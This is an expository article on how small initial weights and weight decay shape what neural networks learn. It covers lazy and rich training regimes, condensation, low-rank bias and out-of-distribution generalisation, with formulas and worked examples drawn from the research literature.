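# Small initial weights and weight decay: their effect on generalisation beyond the training distribution

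## Initial weights, weight decay and generalisation beyond the training data

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable parameters. Most of them are weights, which multiply the signals passing from one layer to the next. Training starts from random weights and changes them in small steps until the network's outputs match a set of examples. Engineers choose the initialisation scale, which is the typical size (standard deviation) of the starting weights, and the weight decay coefficient, which determines how strongly each training step shrinks the weights towards zero. They have mostly tuned both to keep training stable and to raise accuracy on data like the training data. A newer proposal is that small initial weights and strong weight decay also help a network with data unlike anything in its training set.

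### Why training leaves a choice open

Training needs a loss, a number that measures how far the network's outputs lie from the correct ones. At each step a program takes a small batch of examples and computes the gradient g, the rate at which the loss changes with each weight. It then moves every weight w a little way downhill:

w ← w − ηg

The arrow means that the right-hand side replaces the old value, and the learning rate η sets the length of the step. This procedure is called stochastic gradient descent (SGD).

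Modern networks are usually overparameterised, meaning they have more weights than they need to fit their training examples, so many different settings of the weights reach the same low loss. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, compare this to a system of linear equations with more unknowns than equations. For example, a model with two weights might predict w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ and be trained only on examples where x₁ and x₂ are equal and the right answer is twice their common value. Any pair of weights with w₁ + w₂ = 2 then fits perfectly, including (1, 1), (2, 0) and (−50, 52). On a new input with x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 0, these three pairs predict 1, 2 and −50.

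Testing the model on held-out examples does not help here if those examples also have x₁ = x₂. D'Amour and colleagues call a training procedure "underspecified" if it can return many predictors with equally good held-out performance. They worry that choices made for convenience, such as the initialisation scheme, may then determine how the model behaves in use. *Predicting is not Understanding* (2022) formalises this problem. In-distribution (ID) data come from the same probability distribution as the training data, and out-of-distribution (OOD) data come from a different one. The training objective estimates error only on ID data, so it leaves OOD performance undetermined.

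The solution that training reaches is not random. Yeom, Ha and Lee (2026), in *Over-Alignment vs Over-Fitting*, define implicit bias as the tendency of neural networks to favour certain solutions even without an explicit instruction to do so. Researchers have traced this bias to the optimisation method, the architecture, the learning rate and the initialisation scale. D'Angelo, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2024), in *Why Do We Need Weight Decay in Modern Deep Learning?*, argue that weight decay in modern networks is useful only because it changes the course of training, and never as an explicit constraint, even though it appears to be an explicit instruction to keep weights small.

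### The size of the starting weights

Each starting weight usually comes from a normal distribution with mean zero. Two papers from overlapping groups in Shanghai, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Complexity Control Facilitates Reasoning-Based Compositional Generalization in Transformers*, and Hang, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Small Initialization Matters for Large Language Models*, write its standard deviation as

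σ = d^(−γ)

Here d is the number of inputs to the layer (its width) and γ is the initialisation exponent. A larger γ means smaller initial weights. The common default is γ = 0.5, which keeps signals roughly the same size from layer to layer. A neuron adds up d products of a weight and an input, so if the inputs have typical size 1, the sum has variance dσ² = d^(1−2γ). This variance is 1 at any width when γ = 0.5, and falls to 1/d when γ = 1.

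For a layer of width 2048, the default gives a standard deviation of 2048^(−0.5), or about 0.022. Raising γ to 1 gives 1/2048, or about 0.00049, which is 45 times smaller. (The variance at the default is also 0.00049, so it pays to check which of the two quantities a paper reports.)

Other researchers keep the default and multiply every starting weight by a constant m. Setting m × d^(−0.5) equal to d^(−γ) gives the conversion

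m = d^(0.5−γ), or in the other direction, γ = 0.5 − ln m / ln d

The width matters in this conversion, as some worked values show:

| Layer width | σ at γ = 0.5 | σ at γ = 0.8 | m at γ = 0.8 | σ at γ = 1 | m at γ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 0.125 | 0.036 | 0.29 | 0.016 | 0.125 |
| 512 | 0.044 | 0.0068 | 0.15 | 0.0020 | 0.044 |
| 2048 | 0.022 | 0.0022 | 0.10 | 0.00049 | 0.022 |

The same exponent γ shrinks the weights of a wide layer much more than those of a narrow one. A tenfold reduction (m = 0.1) corresponds to γ of about 0.8 at width 2048 but about 1.05 at width 64. Experiments on a small and a large network can therefore use the same γ but depart from the default by quite different amounts.

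A third convention leaves the weights alone and multiplies the network's output by a constant c. Yeom and colleagues do this in their image experiments, where they also divide the learning rate by c. In their theory, they instead multiply the initial weights by α, and they show that the two approaches are essentially equivalent in their two-layer model. A smaller c or α means greater feature learning strength, so training shifts from the lazy regime, where the network's internal features barely change, towards the rich regime, where they change substantially.

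The letter γ has different meanings across this literature. *Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics in Deep Linear Networks* (Jacot, Ged and colleagues, 2021) uses it as the exponent of the variance, so γ = 1 there is an exponent of 0.5 in the formula above. *The Optimization Landscape of SGD Across the Feature Learning Strength* (Atanasov, Meterez and colleagues, 2024) divides the network's output by γ. A larger γ then means stronger feature learning, as it does here, but the quantity is different. In *Three Mechanisms of Feature Learning in a Linear Network* (2024), raising γ instead leads to the lazy regime. Some papers on weight decay use γ for the learning rate. From here on, γ always means the initialisation exponent.

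### How weight decay enters the training step

The older way to keep weights small is an L2 penalty, which adds the sum of the squared weights to the loss. In the notation of D'Angelo and colleagues, with L for the ordinary loss, training minimises

L(w) + (λ/2)‖w‖²

where λ is the weight decay coefficient. The gradient of the extra term is λw, so a step of SGD becomes

w ← (1 − ηλ)w − ηg

With weight decay, each training step first multiplies every weight by a number slightly below 1 and then applies the usual update. Loshchilov and Hutter (2017) explain in *Decoupled Weight Decay Regularization* that, for plain SGD, shrinking the weights this way is equivalent to penalising large weights.

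They also proved that the equivalence fails for Adam, a widely used optimiser. Adam keeps a running average m̂ of each weight's gradient and a running average v̂ of its square, and it moves the weight by m̂ divided by the square root of v̂. Weights with habitually large gradients thus take smaller steps relative to those gradients. If the penalty's gradient λw is included in these averages, Adam rescales it too. If two weights are equal in size, but one has gradients of typical size 1 and the other has gradients of typical size 0.01, the penalty shrinks the second about a hundred times faster than the first, so long as it is small beside both gradients, and no penalty coefficient makes the shrinking uniform.

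Loshchilov and Hutter's remedy was to take the decay out of the gradient and apply it separately. The resulting optimiser is AdamW. Han, Bordt and colleagues (2026), in *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity*, give the update in the form now common for language models, which amounts to

w ← w − η m̂ / (√v̂ + ε) − ηλw

where ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. The last term shrinks all weights by the same proportion, whatever their gradients. With λ = 0.1, which Han and colleagues describe as a kind of default for language model pretraining, and a learning rate of 0.001, each step removes one ten-thousandth of a weight. A weight that received no other updates would halve in about 6,900 steps.

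Values of λ from different papers are not always directly comparable. The original AdamW multiplies the decay by a schedule factor but not by the base learning rate, so its λ corresponds to the product ηλ in the later form. Zhang and colleagues describe their weight decay as a penalty λ‖W‖², without the factor of one half, although their training details for the main experiments specify AdamW. *Correction of Decoupled Weight Decay* (2025) restates that the L2 penalty and weight decay are equivalent only for unmodified SGD, and counts SGD with momentum among the methods for which they differ.

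*Dangers of Bayesian Model Averaging under Covariate Shift* (Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues, 2021) provides an example in which both initial weight scale and weight decay matter. MNIST is a standard collection of handwritten digits, each an image of 28 by 28 pixels, and the pixels near the border are black (value zero) in every image. A first-layer weight attached to such a pixel always multiplies zero, so its gradient is zero and, without weight decay, it keeps its random starting value throughout training. Suppose that noise in a test image sets a hundred of these border pixels to full brightness. With 784 inputs, the default initial scale is 1/28, or 0.036, and the noise adds a random amount of typical size 0.36 to each first-layer neuron's input. At γ = 1, the typical size is 0.013. Weight decay has a similar effect because, at a rate of one ten-thousandth per step, it shrinks the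 idle weights to under 1% of their initial size after 50,000 steps.

Izmailov and colleagues extend the argument to any direction in which the training inputs do not vary. The argument still covers only the parts of a network that the training data do not affect. It gives no reason to expect small initial weights to change what the network learns from the parts of the data that do vary, which is the subject of most of the interesting claims.

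### Several different tests share one name

Ordinary held-out accuracy measures in-distribution (ID) performance, because the test and training examples come from the same source. "Out-of-distribution" (OOD) means only that the sources differ, and researchers use the label for at least four kinds of difference.

One kind of generalisation beyond the training data is to new combinations of familiar parts. Zhang and colleagues train a network to apply pairs of simple arithmetic operations to a number, leave certain pairs out of training, and test the network on those. Training covers each operation in other pairs, so a correct answer counts as compositional generalisation. Their ID test is a little stricter than the definition above, because it uses combinations of number and position that the training set excludes.

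Corrupted images pose a different problem. CIFAR-10 is a collection of small photographs in ten classes, and CIFAR-10-C contains its test images with corruptions such as blur, noise and pixelation. The corruptions change the inputs but not the correct answers, which statisticians call covariate shift. To succeed, the network must be insensitive to the corruptions, but it does not have to combine anything.

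A network trained on ten classes has no output for an eleventh, so its generalisation to new classes cannot be measured directly. In *Feature Learning beyond the Lazy-Rich Dichotomy*, Chou, Le and colleagues (2025) train networks on CIFAR-10 and test them on the hundred classes of CIFAR-100 with a linear probe, which is a linear classifier trained on the network's frozen internal features. The probe measures how well the new classes can be told apart using those features, not how the original network would answer.

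Finally, the test may contain the same groups of examples in different proportions. D'Amour and colleagues cite a system for diagnosing skin lesions that relied on the ink marks surgeons had drawn around suspicious lesions. Marked cancers and unmarked harmless lesions dominate such training data, and a fair test gives more weight to the rare unmarked cancers and marked harmless lesions. If the ink carries real information about the diagnosis in the training data, a network that ignores it must lose some ID accuracy. The other kinds of shift need not involve this trade-off. D'Amour and colleagues distinguish such conflicts from underspecification proper, in which a better predictor would lose no ID accuracy but training fails to single it out.

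Validation loss and plasticity often appear in the same discussions, but neither is an OOD test in any of these senses. Validation loss in language model pretraining, the main measure that Hang and colleagues use, is ordinary held-out performance. Plasticity, which Han and colleagues study, is how well a model learns a new task when trained further. The model updates its weights on examples of the new task, whereas an OOD test measures how it performs without that training.

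### The claim and what would support it

Zhang and colleagues make the claim most directly. They argue that small initial weights and strong weight decay lead a transformer (the type of network behind current language models) to learn the separate rules that make up a task, whereas larger initial weights and weaker decay lead it to memorise whole input–output mappings. The network can then apply the rules to combinations it has not seen. They accept that a stronger preference for rules may make the network somewhat worse at memorising. The broader claim examined here is that, among networks that fit the training data about equally well, those trained from smaller initial weights or with stronger decay do better on out-of-distribution (OOD) data.

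The most direct evidence would be a comparison that changes only the initial weight size or only the weight decay, keeps training fit about the same, and finds higher accuracy on a specified kind of out-of-distribution test. Changing both settings together can show that the combination works, but not which setting matters. The comparison must also report in-distribution accuracy, because a network that improves on everything supports a weaker conclusion than one that improves specifically on unfamiliar data. Repeating runs with different random seeds matters more than usual, because if the training data do not determine out-of-distribution behaviour, chance differences between runs can look like an effect of the setting.

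Training time is a confounder because stronger feature learning generally needs more steps, as Yeom and colleagues note, so a fixed budget may stop a network with small initial weights before it has fitted the data. The learning rate is also a confounder. In most current implementations, weight decay shrinks the weights by a fraction ηλ at each step, where η is the learning rate and λ is the decay coefficient, so changing the learning rate also changes the shrinkage.

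Several results could count against the claim. Among models that fit the training data equally well, OOD accuracy might not change, or might fall. It might also rise as the initial weights shrink to some intermediate scale and then drop as they shrink further, which would support tuning the initial weights but not making them as small as possible. Gains might also appear on one kind of test but not another, in which case better accuracy on unseen combinations would be little evidence of better accuracy on blurred photographs or rare skin lesions.

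## How the size of the initial weights selects a solution

The size of the initial weights determines how far they must move before the network fits its training data. If they start large, small changes are enough, and the network roughly keeps its initial random internal features. Weights that start small have to grow many times over, and the features change as they grow.

### The lazy regime as a linear approximation

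Let θ stand for the full list of a network's weights, θ₀ for their starting values and f(θ, x) for the output on an input x. Close to the start, the output is nearly a linear function of the weights:

f(θ, x) ≈ f(θ₀, x) + ∇f(θ₀, x) · (θ − θ₀)

Each entry of the gradient ∇f(θ₀, x) is the rate at which the output on x changes with one of the weights. The entries may depend on x in a complicated way, but they stay the same throughout training. The right-hand side is therefore a linear model with these entries as its features, and training only sets their coefficients.

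This approximation is good at the beginning of training for any smooth model, as Chizat, Oyallon and Bach (2018), in *On Lazy Training in Differentiable Programming*, point out. They call training lazy when it stays good until the end. How a lazy network generalises depends on its tangent kernel,

K(x, x′) = ∇f(θ₀, x) · ∇f(θ₀, x′)

which measures how much a training step on example x′ changes the output on x. The architecture and the random starting weights fix this kernel before training begins, so it contains nothing specific to the task. In the rich regime the kernel changes during training, and inputs that the task treats alike can become more similar.

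To find out when training is lazy, Chizat and colleagues compare the relative fall in the loss after one small step with the relative change in the features. With squared error, the comparison comes down to the number

κ = ‖f(θ₀) − y‖ × ‖∇²f(θ₀)‖ / ‖∇f(θ₀)‖²

The first factor is the distance between the initial outputs and the labels y. The second derivative ∇²f measures how quickly the features change as the weights move. If κ is far below 1, the loss falls substantially before the features have changed much, and training is lazy. (The condition is sufficient but not necessary.)

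### Scaling the output or the weights

Multiplying the network's output by a constant c multiplies both the gradient and the second derivative by c. Because κ has the squared gradient in its denominator, it falls in proportion to 1/c, and a large c makes training lazy. This assumes that the initial output does not grow with c, which researchers usually ensure by subtracting the initial output or by starting the neurons in pairs whose outputs cancel. Chizat and colleagues prove that, over a fixed training time, the weights then move by an amount of order 1/c and the outputs stay within order 1/c of the linear model's, on both training data and new inputs.

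Scaling the initial weights has the same effect in many networks. One example is a network of q layers with no bias terms, whose neurons are rectified linear units (ReLUs), which pass on positive signals and replace negative ones with zero. Multiplying all its weights by m multiplies its output by m^q, so scaling the initial weights by m is equivalent to setting c = m^q. Making the weights ten times smaller divides the output by 100 in a two-layer network and by 100,000 in a five-layer one.

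A model with two weights shows the difference between the regimes. Its output is (u² − v²)x, both weights start at α so that the output is initially zero, and it is trained on the single example x = 1 with label 1. If the training steps are very small, the product uv stays at α². With α = 10, u ends at 10.025 and v at 9.975, a change of 0.25% each. With α = 0.1, u grows tenfold to 1.00005 and v shrinks tenfold to 0.01. The model's features, 2ux and −2vx, change by the same proportions as the weights.

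The width of a network also affects which regime it trains in. Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler proved in 2018 that networks with a standard initialisation become lazy as all their layers grow infinitely wide. Chizat and colleagues accept this but argue that the networks that perform well in practice are far from that limit. In *An overview of condensation phenomenon in deep learning*, Xu, Zhang and Zhou (2025) locate the boundary between the regimes for two-layer ReLU networks as the number of hidden neurons n goes to infinity. If the weights of both layers start with standard deviation n^(−γ), the boundary is at γ = 0.5. Below it, the first-layer weights move a negligible distance compared with their starting size, and above it they move many times that size. Standard schemes often set the first layer's scale from the number of inputs, which does not grow with n. The first-layer weights are then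 larger than this formula gives, and a very wide network is on the lazy side. Xu and colleagues recommend holding γ fixed, rather than the standard deviation, when widening a network.

Several experiments suggest that lazy networks generalise worse, at least on ID data. Chizat and colleagues trained a two-layer network of 50 neurons to imitate a "teacher" network of three neurons, using 1,000 training points in 100 dimensions. The test loss rose with the initial weight size and levelled off at the loss of the linear model. They also trained widened versions of two image networks, VGG-11 and ResNet-18, on CIFAR-10. Between ordinary scaling and c = 10⁷, test accuracy fell from 89.7% to 61.7% for VGG-11 and from 91.0% to 56.7% for ResNet-18. However, the lazy networks classified only 61.0% and 55.0% of their training images correctly, so much of this gap comes from a failure to fit the data.

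Woodworth, Gunasekar and colleagues (2020) made a cleaner comparison in *Kernel and Rich Regimes in Overparametrized Models*. They trained two-layer networks of 5,000 neurons on MNIST until all reached 100% training accuracy, tuning the learning rate separately for each initial scale. Test error was about 1.4% when the initial weights were up to twice the default and about 2.4% when they were 50 or more times the default. The default is already in the better range, so this result shows that very large initial weights are harmful but gives no reason to go below the default. Woodworth and colleagues expect the best results just outside the lazy regime, and the optimum can lie at an intermediate feature learning strength.

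### A model with a known solution

The same paper contains an exact account of how the initial weights select a solution. Its main model predicts w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + …, as ordinary linear regression does, but builds each coefficient from two trained weights:

wᵢ = uᵢ² − vᵢ²

All the u's and v's start at the same value α. The model can represent the same functions as linear regression, so the two differ only in how training proceeds.

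Woodworth and colleagues study gradient flow, which is gradient descent with infinitely small steps. The gradient for uᵢ is proportional to uᵢ itself, so uᵢ grows or shrinks exponentially, and vᵢ does the reverse. It follows that the trained coefficients have the form

wᵢ = 2α² sinh(zᵢ)

where sinh(z) = (e^z − e^(−z))/2, and z = (z₁, z₂, …) is a weighted sum of the training inputs. When α is large, the zᵢ only need to be small. Since sinh(z) is close to z for small z, the coefficients are then nearly proportional to a weighted sum of the inputs, as in ordinary linear regression. When α is small, the zᵢ have to be large, sinh is nearly exponential, and a modest lead in zᵢ becomes a large lead in wᵢ.

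This leads to their main theorem. If gradient flow fits the training data, it reaches the fitting solution with the smallest value of

Q(w) = α² Σ q(wᵢ/α²), where q(z) = 2 − √(4 + z²) + z arcsinh(z/2)

The preference for small Q is a clear case of implicit bias, because the loss does not include Q. For large α, the ratios wᵢ/α² are small, q(z) is about z²/4, and Q is proportional to the sum of the squared coefficients. Gradient flow therefore finds the fitting solution with the smallest L2 norm, which is the square root of that sum. For small α, q(z) is about |z| ln|z|, and Q divided by ln(1/α²) approaches the L1 norm, |w₁| + |w₂| + …. Minimising this norm tends to give a sparse solution, in which many coefficients are zero.

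### When sparsity helps and when it hurts

If the only training example is x = (2, 1) with label 2, any coefficients with 2w₁ + w₂ = 2 fit it. Of these, (0.8, 0.4) has the smallest L2 norm and (1, 0) has the smallest L1 norm.

Now test both on x = (0, 1), which breaks the two-to-one ratio between the features. Suppose first that feature 1 is the true cause of the label, so the correct rule is y = x₁ and the correct answer is 0. The L1 solution gives exactly 0, and the L2 solution gives 0.4. If feature 2 is the true cause instead, the rule is y = 2x₂ and the correct answer is 2. The L1 solution still gives 0 and is wrong by 2, whereas the L2 solution is wrong by 1.6. The formula for wᵢ also gives the solutions in between:

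| Starting size α | Solution (w₁, w₂) | Output on (0, 1) | Error if feature 1 is the cause | Error if feature 2 is the cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very large | (0.800, 0.400) | 0.400 | 0.400 | 1.600 |
| 1 | (0.803, 0.394) | 0.394 | 0.394 | 1.606 |
| 0.1 | (0.952, 0.097) | 0.097 | 0.097 | 1.903 |
| 0.01 | (0.995, 0.010) | 0.010 | 0.010 | 1.990 |
| Close to zero | (1, 0) | 0 | 0 | 2 |

Every row fits the training example perfectly. Smaller initial weights steadily improve the answer on the unfamiliar input in one case and steadily worsen it in the other, and nothing in the training data distinguishes the two cases. Sparsity helps only if the sparse solution uses the right feature. Here it uses feature 1, because that feature has the larger value in the training example and so needs a smaller coefficient. Recording feature 2 in a unit a quarter of the size would change the training example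 to (2, 4) and the L1 solution to (0, 0.5), which relies on feature 2 instead.

The pattern arises because feature 1 is twice as large as feature 2, which makes u₁ grow exponentially at twice the rate of u₂. When α = 0.01, u₁ must grow about a hundredfold to bring w₁ close to 1, and in the same time u₂ grows tenfold, to 0.1. Squaring these weights gives coefficients of about 1 and 0.01. When α is large, training stops after both weights have grown by a tiny percentage, while the coefficients are still in a ratio of two to one.

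So the weights, measured relative to their starting size, follow the same path from any α and differ only in where they stop. Pellegrini and Biroli (2020), in *An analytic theory of shallow networks dynamics for hinge loss classification*, find something similar in a ReLU network with one hidden layer. With unlimited training data, its weights follow the same path for every output scale, and the scale affects only the speed. But with a finite training set, a network with a large output scale fits all its examples and stops while still lazy.

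Woodworth and colleagues show that when only r of d features affect the label, the L1 solution needs on the order of r ln d training examples to generalise well, while the L2 solution needs on the order of d. With 5 relevant features out of 1,000, that is about 35 examples compared with 1,000, ignoring constant factors. This problem is sparse by construction, and its test data come from the same distribution as its training data. Some problems need an exponentially small α to get close to the L1 solution, although versions of the model with three or more layers get close with much more moderate values.

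The preference for few features also depends on the architecture, because each feature in this model has its own weights. A single linear neuron instead receives all the features and outputs a(b · x), where b is its vector of incoming weights and a is its outgoing weight. Every update to b is a multiple of the training input (2, 1), so if b starts near zero, it ends up pointing along (2, 1). The fitted coefficients are then (0.8, 0.4), the L2 solution, even though the initial weights are small. *Get rich quick* (Kunin, Raventós and colleagues, 2024) derives the general form of this result for one linear neuron. In fully connected networks, small initial weights favour few directions in the input space, and such a direction can mix many features.

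### How neurons condense

Condensation is the form this preference takes in networks with many neurons. In a two-layer ReLU network, each neuron contributes a · max(0, b · x) to the output. While all the weights are tiny, the output is close to zero, so the error on each example is essentially its label, whatever the other neurons are doing. The force on a neuron's incoming weights then has the direction of

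p = Σ yᵢxᵢ

where the sum covers the training examples that activate the neuron, meaning those with b · xᵢ > 0. A neuron with a positive outgoing weight turns towards p, and one with a negative outgoing weight turns away from it.

Kunin and colleagues write separate equations for a neuron's direction and size. Let φ be the angle between b and p for a neuron with positive a, let s = a‖b‖ be the neuron's size, and suppose that a and ‖b‖ start equal. Then

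dφ/dt = −‖p‖ sin φ and ds/dt = 2‖p‖ s cos φ

The neuron's turning speed does not depend on its size, but its growth rate is proportional to its size. While p is fixed, these equations keep s sin²φ constant, so a neuron that starts at a right angle to p has grown about 33-fold by the time it is within 10 degrees of p. If it started at a size of 0.000001, it has reached only 0.000033, and the network's output is still close to zero. If it started at 0.1, it would have to reach 3.3, and with labels of about 1 the network would fit the data before the neuron had finished turning. Small initial weights therefore let the neurons line up before the loss begins to fall.

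Neurons that respond to the same examples have the same p, so they converge on the same direction or its opposite. *Early Neuron Alignment in Two-layer ReLU Networks with Small Initialization* (Min, Vidal and Mallada, 2023) illustrates this with 50 neurons and two-dimensional data. The neurons began with small weights that pointed in all directions. By the end of the alignment phase, each neuron pointed along one of two directions or had stopped responding to any training example. The weights in the two groups then grew, and the loss dropped sharply twice before approaching zero.

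Neurons whose incoming weights point in the same direction are redundant. Xu and colleagues note that two ReLU neurons, one with incoming weights 2b and outgoing weight a₁ and the other with incoming weights b and outgoing weight a₂, act exactly like one neuron with incoming weights b and outgoing weight 2a₁ + a₂. A wide network whose neurons fall into a few aligned groups can therefore compute only what a narrow network can.

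The network becomes more complex once the first groups of neurons have grown. These groups account for part of the labels, so the remaining errors produce different gradients, and neurons gather along new directions. Xu and colleagues show this by training 100 ReLU neurons, with initial weights of standard deviation 0.0001, to fit a curve made of four ReLU functions. The number of distinct directions rose during training. They also trained a small convolutional network on MNIST from weights with a standard deviation of about 10⁻⁸. Its 32 filters ended up in two opposite directions, yet it classified 97.6% of the test images correctly. They report no comparable run with ordinary initial weights, so the result shows only that heavy condensation is compatible with good accuracy on a simple task. Their overview also links condensation in transformers to stronger reasoning.

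The theory is less complete for deeper ReLU networks. Bantzis, Simon and Jacot (2025), in *Saddle-To-Saddle Dynamics in Deep ReLU Networks*, study the direction in which the weights move away from zero fastest. They prove that, along this direction, one singular value of the weight matrix in layer ℓ is at least ℓ^(1/4) times larger than any other, so the matrix acts mostly along a single direction. The guarantee is weak at ordinary depths, since the factor is only 2 in layer 16. They suggest, but do not prove, that training then passes through stages of increasing complexity.

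The first stage can learn several features at once. In *A Theory of Saddle Escape in Deep Nonlinear Networks*, Rawal and DeWeese (2026) study single-output networks with targets that combine several features. They find that all the features emerge together, along the direction E[yx], the average of each input multiplied by its label. In the example above, this direction is (4, 2), whichever feature is the cause. A feature that is only correlated with the cause contributes to E[yx] in the same way as the cause, so early alignment does not distinguish between them.

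### Why smaller weights lengthen training

In a network with more than one layer, all the gradients are zero when all the weights are zero, because the gradient for each layer contains the product of the other layers' weights. The loss is not at a minimum there, so this point is a saddle. A network with tiny weights starts near the saddle and moves away slowly.

Rawal and DeWeese calculate how long the escape takes when r of the layers start at a small scale ε and the rest start at ordinary scale. Each small layer grows at a rate proportional to the product of the other small layers, so a typical weight s in these layers roughly follows

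ds/dt ∝ s^(r−1)

With one small layer, neither the growth rate nor the escape time depends on ε. With two, growth is exponential and the escape time is proportional to ln(1/ε). With three or more, it is proportional to ε^(−(r−2)). Reducing ε from 0.1 to 0.01 doubles the escape time for two small layers, but multiplies it by 10 for three and by 1,000 for five. Escape also takes longer if the inputs are only weakly correlated with the labels, because the escape time is inversely proportional to the length of E[yx].

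These results apply to fully connected networks with smooth activation functions, trained by gradient flow on squared error. Adam should be less affected by tiny gradients because it divides them by their typical size, and together with weight decay it can also erase the initial weights. Even so, the calculation shows that training time can be a serious confounder, since a network with very small initial weights might look simple only because it has not finished learning.

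### The balance between layers

Two networks can start with the same output scale and still learn in different ways, because one may have most of its weight in the first layer and the other in the last. For the linear neuron a(b · x), gradient flow with equal learning rates keeps the difference

δ = a² − ‖b‖²

constant throughout training. The reason is that the gradient for b is proportional to a, and the gradient for a is proportional to b in the same way, so a² and ‖b‖² always change by equal amounts. Kunin and colleagues call a start with positive δ upstream, because the earlier layer then learns faster. A start with negative δ is downstream, and one with δ = 0 is balanced.

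Training can be lazy even when the initial output is tiny. Suppose that a = 10 and ‖b‖ = 0.001. To produce coefficients of total length 1, ‖b‖ has to grow to about 0.1, while a rises only from 10 to 10.0005. The tangent kernel of this neuron is a²(x · x′) + (b · x)(b · x′). The nearly constant a² term dominates it, so the kernel barely changes even though ‖b‖ grows a hundredfold. Kunin and colleagues conclude that rapid feature learning in linear networks requires balanced layers.

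ReLU networks behave differently, because the direction of b determines which inputs activate the neuron. In an upstream start, b is small and turns quickly, so the set of active neurons for each input changes, and the features change with it. In a downstream start, b is large and hardly turns, and training mainly adjusts the outgoing weights on top of random features. Kunin and colleagues repeated the teacher–student experiment of Chizat and colleagues while varying both the overall scale and δ. Test loss was lowest with a small overall scale and an upstream start.

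They also tried upstream starts in larger networks. An upstream start reduced the number of training examples a network needed to learn an artificial hierarchical task. In a one-layer transformer learning modular arithmetic, they shrank only the initial embedding weights, which make up less than 6% of the parameters. The transformer then took much less time to go from memorising its training examples to solving held-out ones.

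Experiments that shrink different layers therefore test different things. Multiplying all the weights by 0.1 makes δ a hundred times smaller and brings the layers closer to balance, relative to the size the weights must eventually reach. Shrinking only the first layer moves the network upstream, and shrinking only the last layer moves it downstream.

In *From Lazy to Rich*, Dominé, Anguita and colleagues (2024) work out what each layer of a two-layer linear network contains after training. When the layers are balanced, the network learns the strongest patterns in the data first, and both layers end up reflecting the structure of the task. When one layer starts much larger than the other, it stays close to task-agnostic, while the smaller layer becomes specific to the task. The tangent kernel barely changes in this case, so the network counts as lazy even though its smaller layer has learned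 the task's structure.

This hidden structure can help with later learning. Dominé and colleagues trained networks on living things and their properties, then added a new property and trained on it for a single item, leaving the other parameters fixed. Networks with balanced layers or a small first layer extended the property to related items in line with the hierarchy, but those with a large first layer did not. This test is closer to a measure of plasticity than of OOD accuracy because it involves further training.

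## How weight decay changes what is learned

Networks multiply the weights of successive layers together, so a penalty on squared weights removes weak signals completely while leaving strong ones nearly intact. In a model with one weight for each signal, the same penalty shrinks every signal by the same proportion.

### Penalising two factors penalises their product

Suppose a model's output is the product of two weights, a and b, and the product should match a signal of strength s, where s is above zero. Training minimises

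½(ab − s)² + (λ/2)(a² + b²)

Only the product p = ab affects the fit, so for any given p the penalty favours the cheapest pair of factors. The sum a² + b² is never less than 2|ab|, and equals it when a and b have the same size. The cheapest pair therefore costs λ|p|, and the problem becomes minimising

½(p − s)² + λ|p|

For positive p, the slope of this expression is p − s + λ, which is zero at p = s − λ. If λ is at least s, the slope is positive for every positive p, so the minimum is at zero. Hence

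ab = max(s − λ, 0)

With λ = 0.5, a signal of strength 3 shrinks to 2.5 and a signal of strength 0.4 vanishes. A single weight in place of the product ab would settle at s/(1 + λ), which gives 2 and 0.27. The ratio between the two signals would then be the same however strong the decay.

A signal can also be weak because it is rare. If a feature equals 1 in a fraction f of the examples and 0 in the rest, the fitting term counts only f times as much, and the solution becomes max(s − λ/f, 0). With λ = 0.5, a signal of strength 3 shrinks to 2.5 if it is always present, to 0.5 if it appears in a fifth of the examples, and to 0 if it appears in a tenth. The effect on unfamiliar data depends on whether the lost signals were noise or rare but valid patterns.

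With three factors, strong decay and small initial weights can prevent learning. Near zero, each of three equal weights a follows da/dt = sa² − λa, so it grows only if a is above λ/s. For s = 3 and λ = 0.5, this threshold is about 0.17, so weights that start at 0.1 decay to zero even though the signal is strong. This is less likely with AdamW, because its gradient steps are about η in size however small the gradient is, while decay removes only ηλ times an already tiny weight.

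### Low rank in trained networks

A weight matrix stretches its inputs by different amounts along different perpendicular directions. These amounts are its singular values, and its rank is the number of them above zero. For a product of two matrices, W = ABᵀ, the counterpart of a² + b² ≥ 2|ab| is

½(‖A‖² + ‖B‖²) ≥ ‖W‖∗

where the nuclear norm ‖W‖∗ is the sum of W's singular values. Kobayashi, Akram and von Oswald (2024), in *Weight decay induces low-rank attention layers*, prove that an L2 penalty on A and B has the same local minima as a nuclear-norm penalty on W, among matrices of the rank that the factors can reach. This holds for any differentiable loss. In a two-layer linear network with suitably standardised inputs, the solution is the scalar formula applied to each signal separately: those below λ disappear and the others lose λ.

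The two penalties are equal when AᵀA = BᵀB, which is the matrix form of the balance between layers. In a linear neuron, weight decay makes the otherwise constant imbalance δ shrink in proportion to e^(−2λt), so a neuron with any upstream or downstream initialisation gradually becomes balanced. Kobayashi and colleagues show that the gap between the two penalties also closes exponentially fast, so the pressure towards low rank begins long before training converges.

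The theorem applies directly to transformers. Their attention layers, which combine information from different positions in a text, multiply the key matrix by the query matrix and the value matrix by an output projection, with no nonlinearity in between. Kobayashi and colleagues trained language models of 125 million parameters with AdamW and measured the fraction of singular values needed to make up 95% of their sum. This fraction fell clearly as they increased weight decay in the attention layers, and it was already noticeably lower at λ = 0.1. The results were similar for a vision transformer trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs.

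The effect on accuracy was much smaller. The next table gives some of their test perplexities, which measure how badly a model predicts text.

| λ in feed-forward layers | Attention λ = 0 | Attention λ = 0.1 | Attention λ = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.00 | 11.92 | 12.02 |
| 0.1 | 11.72 | 11.67 | 11.70 |
| 0.25 | 11.63 | 11.52 | 11.58 |

Weight decay in the attention layers improves perplexity slightly up to a value of 0.1 and worsens it beyond that. In the feed-forward layers, where the theorem does not apply because a nonlinearity separates the matrices, decay improves perplexity by about 0.4, several times as much as in the attention layers.

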